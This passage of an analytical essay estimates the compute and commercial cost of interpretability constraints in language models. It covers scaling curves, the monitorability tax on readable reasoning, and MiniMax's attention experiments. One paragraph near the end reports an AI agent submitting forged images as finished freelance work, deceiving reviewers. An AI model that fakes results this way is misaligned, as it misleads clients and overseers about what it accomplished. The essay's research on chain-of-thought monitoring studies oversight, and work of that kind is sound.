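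task loss = K · (L − E)^κ + E_task

Here E and E_task are floors, and K and κ are constants fitted to the data. Curves of this type also predicted the losses of models trained with 20 times the compute of any model used in the fit.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to show that these curves depend heavily on the training data. Changing the model size, learning rate or weight decay had little effect, as did replacing a Llama transformer with Mamba. They conclude that two models with similar losses on the same data will perform about equally on downstream tasks.

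If that held in general, it would almost settle the question in favour of loss. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the models only on short multiple-choice questions. Allen-Zhu's linear models, Mamba2 among them, also roughly matched transformers on questions of that kind, but not on retrieval. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also did not fine-tune the models, and weight decay had its effect after fine-tuning. Some outside models strayed from the curve, possibly because they used the same weights to read tokens in and to write them out, though the study did not test that explanation. If it is right, a change to the output layer can move a model off the curve, and concept modules might do the same because they change how a model's output is computed.

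To test a constraint, researchers would train ordinary models of several sizes and fit the curve for each task. They would then train constrained models of several sizes on the same text, with the same tokenizer, and plot them on the same axes. If the constrained models fall on the curve, within the variation between random seeds, the penalty measured in pretraining loss equals the penalty measured in task loss. If they lie above it, the difference can be converted into compute.

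Suppose a constrained model's task loss is m times as far above its floor as the curve predicts for a model with its general loss. If the general loss of ordinary models falls towards its floor as C^(−γ), as in the earlier curve, then their task loss falls towards its own floor as C^(−γκ). Solving for the budget at which an ordinary model has the same task loss gives

task penalty = loss penalty × m^(1/(γκ))

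Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted γ = 0.317. With that value and κ = 1, a loss 10% too far above the floor multiplies the penalty by 1.35, and a loss 50% too far above it multiplies the penalty by 3.6. Even a small departure from the curve therefore matters, and researchers would need several seeds to detect one. The PRISM comparison was a small version of this test that used multiple-choice accuracy instead of task loss. Repeating it with separate curves for mathematics, code and long inputs, before and after identical post-training, would show in which of these areas, and at which stage, a constraint reduces performance.

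The remaining step, from task loss to accuracy, is less dependable. Lourie and colleagues (2025) examined published attempts to extrapolate task performance from smaller models. Patel and colleagues report that Lourie's team found only a minority of the fits extrapolated reliably, and according to Sagawa and Kojima, even small changes to the experimental set-up could break them. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by training ordinary models both weaker and stronger than the constrained one. They can then estimate the task penalty by interpolating between measured scores, without assuming any formula for larger models.

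### The cost of readable reasoning

Pretraining loss cannot reflect one kind of interpretability constraint, the requirement that a model's reasoning be monitorable. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Researchers call the reasoning monitorable if a reader can use it to predict what the model will do. Two models post-trained from the same pretrained model have the same pretraining loss, but one may write out its reasoning in full while the other leaves out most of its steps.

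Readable reasoning requires extra compute when the model runs. Written reasoning can take thousands of tokens, and *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a growing effort to replace it with latent reasoning, in which the model passes along internal states that nobody can read as text. In 2025 OpenAI proposed measuring a "monitorability tax", the extra compute needed to run a model with more monitorable reasoning at equal capability. For example, a developer might replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reaches the same scores by reasoning at length. This is also a compute penalty, but it recurs with every answer, while a training penalty occurs once.

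Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) provide figures for estimating such a tax in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to shorten its reasoning, which made the reasoning less complete and less clear. They then trained the model to write reasoning that is more informative about its answer.

| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
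|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 42% | 82% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 24% | 73% |

Task scores on MMLU-Pro and AIME stayed the same or improved, so the penalty was in extra tokens. Suppose shortening had cut the typical reasoning from 1,000 tokens to 600. Keeping 80% of the savings would mean using 680 tokens, a tax of about 1.13 (680/600), to recover roughly half of the monitorability lost on GPQA. Returning to the original length would mean a tax of 1.67. The tradeoff was worst on AIME, the test most dependent on long reasoning, where the model lost more than a quarter of its token savings and recovered less than a quarter of the lost monitorability.

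Reasoning sometimes becomes more monitorable without any training aimed at that. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) applied ordinary reinforcement learning to two small reasoning models, rewarding only correct answers and proper format. They planted hints in test questions and measured how well a monitor could tell from the written reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers the monitor caught, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it cleared. Within the first 300 training steps, this score rose by 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by between −0.04 and +0.09.

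The improvement in monitorability depended on the training data. Training on instruction following or on a mixture of subjects helped most, while training the larger model on science alone made its reasoning on code much less monitorable. Gains in task scores did not reliably come with gains in monitorability. Xiong and colleagues also found little sign that the answers depended more on the written reasoning after training. They attribute the improvement mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, so a monitor may do better even if the text is no more faithful an account of how the model reached its answer. Letting the models write longer reasoning during training could also raise their task scores but reduce the gain in monitorability.

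## Agentic work and competitive position

AI developers now compete heavily on coding and other agentic tasks. If an interpretability constraint mainly harmed performance on these tasks, a model with a small penalty in pretraining loss could still be hard to sell. Nobody has compared an interpretable model with a matched ordinary one on them. The most useful production evidence comes from MiniMax, a Chinese company that restricted attention in its models, went back to full attention, and then restricted it again in a different way.

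### MiniMax's first hybrid

MiniMax-Text-01 used full attention in some layers and Lightning Attention, a linear attention method, in the others. Haohai Sun, who led pretraining for the later MiniMax-M2, recalls in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that this hybrid looked just as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, including MMLU, MATH and LongBench (which tests long inputs). At a larger scale, it had clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts to reach an answer.

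MiniMax then built a test for this weakness that took less compute, and adjusted the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. Sun was not reassured, because such a test may track real performance at one scale but not at the next, and the hybrid could have had other weaknesses nobody had thought to test.

The compute penalty on multi-hop reasoning may not have grown with scale. MiniMax's smaller models may have been too weak for multi-hop tests to reveal the penalty. Most of Allen-Zhu's models were too weak in this way on the two-step question about years of birth.

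Sun compares benchmark scores, not losses, so this history doesn't show whether a loss measurement would have given a warning. It is evidence against another common shortcut, using easy benchmarks to predict performance on hard ones.

### Sliding windows in M2

M2 has 230 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion of them for each token. Before settling on full attention in every layer, MiniMax tried hybrids in which part of the attention covered only a sliding window of recent tokens. It built these by converting full-attention models and continuing to pretrain them for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares full attention with such a hybrid at the end of pretraining.

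| Test after pretraining | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Learning from examples in the prompt (HELMET) | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| Common words, 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Several lookups, 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Common words, 128,000 tokens (RULER) | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Several lookups, 128,000 tokens (RULER) | 99.0 | 93.0 |
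| Translation from Kalamang to English (MTOB) | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Translation from English to Kalamang (MTOB) | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The common-words test requires the model to find the most frequent words in a long list. In the translation test, the model has to learn Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, from reference material in the prompt.

The two designs tied on exam questions, mathematics and both RULER tests at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the hybrid fell 18 points behind on the common-words test but only 6 on the lookup test. The remaining full attention can still find the one passage needed for a lookup, but counting words requires the whole text.

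MiniMax then fine-tuned both models and tested them again. The last seven rows of the next table are agentic tasks.

| Test after fine-tuning | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 86.7 | 86.7 | 0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 38.9 | 39.6 | +0.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.3 | 72.7 | −2.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 80.5 | 80.1 | −0.4 |
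| IFBench (following instructions) | 23.1 | 27.2 | +4.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing repositories) | 54.7 | 50.2 | −4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 26.7 | 23.8 | −2.9 |
| BrowseComp-zh (web research in Chinese) | 32.8 | 28.7 | −4.1 |
| GAIA-103 (general assistance) | 53.4 | 51.5 | −1.9 |
| XBench-ds (web research) | 58.0 | 63.0 | +5.0 |
| τ²-Bench retail (customer service) | 62.3 | 67.5 | +5.2 |
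| τ²-Bench telecom (customer service) | 32.5 | 21.0 | −11.5 |

The hybrid was ahead by 0.4 points on average over the first five tests and behind by 2.1 on the agentic ones. A constraint that does most of its harm on agentic work would produce this pattern, but the agentic tests are small. The difference on GAIA is two questions out of 103. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, the 4.5-point difference is about 1.4 standard errors if each model attempted every problem once. The telecom result is the clearest, at about two standard errors, but the hybrid did better on the retail version of the same benchmark. The sampling error on the seven-test average is roughly as large as the difference.

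*The MiniMax-M2 Series* attributes the pattern to context length. The sliding-window models did significantly worse on agentic tasks and other tests with more than 32,000 tokens of context, while differences on shorter tests were small and mixed. The RULER scores support this explanation much more strongly than the agentic scores do.

The hybrids began as full-attention models, so these models aren't a matched pair. Sun says the attention heads responsible for retrieval form early in pretraining, and continued training can hardly change them after that. Some of the penalty may therefore come from imposing the restriction late, as with the sparse autoencoders that researchers insert into finished models.

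### Long reasoning and long agentic tasks

The hybrid tied on AIME, even though AIME requires thousands of tokens of reasoning, but fell behind on repairing software. One explanation is that a model can solve a mathematics problem without remembering most of what it has written. Scholak (2025), in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, describes a method called Delethink, in which a model reasons in chunks of 8,000 tokens and keeps only the last part of each chunk. Models trained this way matched models trained with the full 24,000 tokens of reasoning.

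Agentic work depends more on distant context. A coding agent may need an error message from fifty steps earlier, or its own reason for rejecting an approach. M2 keeps its reasoning from previous turns, and MiniMax found that deleting that reasoning consistently lowered agent performance. The drop was largest on web research and software engineering, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

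A good score on competition mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a constrained model will do well as an agent. Like the retrieval failures of linear models, this concern applies most to interpretability constraints that limit how tokens exchange information, and much less to a concept module at the output.

### The return to sparse attention in M3

MiniMax's next generation, M3, restricts attention again, but the model selects which earlier tokens to use, as *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes. For each new token, a small component scores every earlier token against it. The component divides the earlier tokens into blocks of 128, gives each block the score of its highest-scoring token, and selects 16 blocks, always including the most recent. Ordinary attention then runs only on those blocks, which hold at most 2,048 tokens. With a million tokens of input,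 this reduces attention compute per token by a factor of 28.4.

Lai and colleagues compared three versions of a model with 109 billion parameters, each trained on 3 trillion tokens. One used full attention throughout, one used sparse attention almost from the start, and one switched from full to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted |
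|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 44.8 | 44.0 | 45.7 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| Perplexity on SWE-bench | 1.216 | 1.218 | 1.216 |
| Perplexity on τ²-bench | 1.155 | 1.148 | 1.150 |

The first two versions are close to a matched pair. Their training losses were nearly indistinguishable throughout, and they also scored about equally on knowledge, mathematics, short programs and retrieval. After extra training on long texts, the converted model also matched full attention on RULER with 128,000 tokens (72.1 against 72.0). It was 1.4 points behind on tests of finding frequent words, far less than the 18 points that M2's sliding windows lost on a similar test.

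So the penalty depended on how MiniMax restricted attention and not only on how much. In a smaller experiment by Lai and colleagues, a sliding-window model had higher perplexity on text from agentic tasks throughout training than the sparse model with the same budget of tokens per step. Researchers can apparently detect the harm from a fixed window by measuring loss on the right kind of text. Developers of interpretable models could measure loss on records of agents at work, long before their own models are good enough to act as agents.

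Lai and colleagues reported perplexity on SWE-bench but not how many agentic tasks the three versions completed, so the versions' near-identical perplexities are reassuring only if loss predicts success on such tasks. They also acknowledge a remaining gap in long-context retrieval and leave reinforcement learning and agentic deployment for later work. MiniMax says M3 performs at the frontier on long agentic benchmarks, but there is no full-attention version of M3 to compare it with.

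Another experiment by Lai and colleagues illustrates how little ordinary training does to teach retrieval. When the scoring component learned only from next-token prediction, the model did well on short inputs but poorly at finding facts in long ones. Retrieval improved when they also trained the component to imitate the main attention's choices. A constraint that makes retrieval harder to learn could also need its own training signal.

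While developing M2, MiniMax also found a structural change that helped most on mathematics. It trained two mixture-of-experts models with the same total parameters, active parameters and training tokens. One sent each token through 2 of 32 experts, and the other through 8 of 128 smaller ones. The smaller experts raised MATH from 19.6% to 24.1% and HumanEval from 29.7% to 32.5% (a gain within sampling error), but MMLU only from 39.8% to 40.2%. Monet's many small experts could likewise help its reasoning instead of hurting it.

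### Developers who kept hybrids

Other companies drew a different conclusion about mixing full and linear attention. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announces a 397-billion-parameter model that combines Gated DeltaNet layers with a mixture of experts, and claims outstanding results on reasoning, coding and agentic tasks. An independent review, *Qwen3.5: Nobody Agrees on Attention Anymore*, found the model well-rounded but not the best in any single category. The model easily beat Alibaba's earlier Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has more than a trillion parameters. Improvements elsewhere in a model can therefore outweigh any performance lost to its attention design, but that loss can't be measured here without an otherwise identical model that uses full attention.

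Kimi Linear has one full-attention layer for every three linear-attention layers. Scholak reports that it matched or beat a full-attention model on AIME 2025, MATH-500 and a programming benchmark after both were fine-tuned the same way. Kimi Linear has 48 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as M2.

*Every Attention Matters* (2025) compares the hybrid Ring-mini-linear-2.0 with its counterpart Ring-mini-2.0 on mathematics and reading. Once again, the hybrid did as well as its counterpart in mathematics but worse at using details from the input. The two tied at 82.9% on one set of olympiad problems, and the hybrid was slightly ahead on a Chinese contest. On DROP, where the model answers questions by finding and combining details in a passage, the hybrid scored 83.2% against 88.6%.

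The number of full-attention layers matters too. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) objects that developers often judge linear models on short tests such as MMLU, where linear attention also saves the least. On RULER, scores rose steadily as the researchers kept more full-attention layers. NVIDIA's Jet-Nemotron uses a search to decide which layers need full attention. Scholak describes a version with 36 layers, of which 3 have full attention, 7 have sliding windows and 26 are linear. Those layers can be arranged in about 30 billion ways, too many to compare by hand.

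The conversion method can also change the result. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) reports that converting three quarters of the layers in two finished models to attention windows of 256 tokens substantially harmed both reasoning and retrieval. The paper's own procedure, which used Gated DeltaNet in the same proportion of layers, largely preserved both. By September 2026, Qwen and LongCat had also released models with sparse attention, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). Restricted attention is compatible with a competitive product, but developers needed several attempts to find versions that kept the abilities agents need.

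### Converting a penalty into delay

A compute penalty can be turned into the time by which a constrained model trails the frontier. At the sixfold yearly fall in required training compute that Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a developer with a compute penalty P and a fixed budget must wait

delay = 12 × ln(P) / ln(6) months

before improvements in efficiency make up for the penalty.

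| Compute penalty | Example | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Extra arithmetic of a concept module at 5.7 billion weights | 8 days |
| 2.6 | Highest loss penalty measured for PRISM | 6 months |
| 10 | Sparse autoencoder in GPT-4 | 15 months |
| 100 | Weight-sparse models, low estimate | 31 months |
| 1,000 | Weight-sparse models, high estimate | 46 months |

The developer could avoid the delay by multiplying its training spending by the penalty. For a model near the frontier, this is expensive at a penalty of 2.6 and impossible at 1,000.

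This calculation has a serious weakness because it assumes that the loss penalty equals the task penalty, which is the point in dispute. Ho and colleagues' rate comes from benchmark scores, while most of the penalties in the table come from loss. Better data and post-training can raise benchmark scores without lowering pretraining loss by as much. If the compute needed to reach a given loss fell only threefold each year, a loss penalty of 10 would mean a delay of 25 months in loss, and the delay in useful work could be longer or shorter.

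At the sixfold annual rate, if the task penalty is m times the loss penalty, the delay on that task is 12 × ln(m) / ln(6) months longer than the loss penalty implies, whatever the size of the loss penalty. A factor of 1.4, typical of the discrepancies in the PRISM pairs, adds about two months. Allen-Zhu's Gated DeltaNet model had no penalty in perplexity but a penalty above 5.9 on finding facts in long texts. A developer who measured only perplexity would expect no delay but would be at least a year behind on that task.

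The formula also leaves out growth in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training budgets grew at that rate too, effective compute would rise 15-fold a year, and penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000 would mean delays of 10, 20 and 31 months. The constrained model would be just as far behind in ability, but frontier models would take less time to advance by that amount.

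Either way, the developer stays behind by the same interval for as long as the penalty lasts. The calculation assumes that new training methods help constrained and ordinary models equally, but methods that depend on dense matrix multiplication might do little for a weight-sparse model.

### Small general gaps and large commercial ones

A delay of a few months matters more for some customers' tasks than for others. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on it, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the difference equals about four months of progress.

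The gap was much wider on paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours, and human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports acceptance rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. A four-month lead in general ability coincided with about twice as many acceptable projects.

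Different companies built these two models with different data, compute and post-training, so they are not a matched pair. Neither is interpretable by design, and Anthropic itself published the comparison. Results also depend on how testers run the agents. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that in an earlier round in July, Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project while other models had $50.

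The wider gap doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is further behind on freelance work than on other things, either. Fable 5 scored 16.1% in July, so the best score rose by 25 points in about four months. At that pace, 20 points is a little over three months of progress, close to the four months from the capabilities index. Scores on the freelance index are currently rising fast, so a short delay makes a large difference to the number of projects a model can complete.

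The same could happen to an interpretable model whose task penalty equals its loss penalty. Four months of progress corresponds to a compute penalty between about 1.9 and 2.6, depending on whether one counts growth in computing power. The PRISM models had loss penalties of 1.7 to 2.6. If the comparison held, a frontier model with such a penalty might complete only half as many freelance projects as an ordinary rival. The effect would be smaller for work that both models nearly always get right, or that neither can do.

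In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for employees, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index.

### Whether buyers would accept the penalty

The case that even a small penalty is commercially fatal rests on long tasks and on how people choose models. Errors compound over many steps, so a modest difference in reliability can decide whether an agent finishes. Buyers with hard problems also want the best model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable 5.2 no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic similarly said that Fable 5's lead widened on such tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A constrained model might therefore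 satisfy most users but lose the customers who want agents for long projects.

A weakness in coding could also slow the developer's own research. According to Raschka, MiniMax estimates that M2.7 handles 30 to 50% of the daily work of running its reinforcement-learning experiments. The estimate is internal, and Raschka points out that outsiders can't reproduce it. A company whose model was worse at this work would improve its next model more slowly, so the delay could grow from one generation to the next.

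The freelance results weaken the argument from compounding errors. In July, projects that took people longer were not consistently harder for the agents, although in programming longer tasks do tend to be harder. The agents' setup may partly explain this. A second agent inspected each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction, so the first could repair mistakes that would otherwise have ruined the project. A constrained model that made more mistakes could make up some of its disadvantage this way, but it would use more compute per task.

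Understanding a model might help developers improve it. When MiniMax converted M2 to sliding windows, it could have avoided some of the damage by keeping full attention in the heads that retrieve information, but Sun says the team could not find them all. With a readable map of those heads, the team would have known which ones to leave unchanged. OpenAI correctly predicted a weight-sparse model's mistakes on nested lists, but that was a far simpler case. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of insight saves enough work to offset a tenfold penalty, let alone a hundredfold one.

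Customers might value interpretability for similar reasons. In one of the July freelance projects, GPT-5.5 submitted forged images of a 3D model, and a reviewer could detect the forgery only by opening the model and checking its geometry. Automated reviewers overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. A buyer who can't easily check an agent's work has reason to prefer an agent whose internal state would show that it was inventing a result. Current concept modules may not detect this, since their labels are too general, but they let users steer a model with little apparent loss in test scores.

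Regulated uses are a more immediate market. American lenders, for example, must tell a rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision. Such buyers may compare an interpretable language model with a much simpler statistical model rather than with the strongest agent on the market. Their tasks are also usually short, so a weakness on long tasks would matter less. But an explanation that covers only the last step of the model's computation might not satisfy a regulator.

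The overhead of an interpretable design can also shrink as models grow, as the extra arithmetic of a concept module does. Software support is harder to predict. Agents repeatedly send the same files and history to a model, so companies save money by storing the processed text, which is called prefix caching. Many linear designs lacked good support for prefix caching when MiniMax chose full attention for M2, and Scholak says caching can erase their cost advantage in practice. A concept module leaves attention unchanged, so it could use the existing software. A weight-sparse model would need new software, and perhaps new chips, before its running costs could compete with an ordinary model's.
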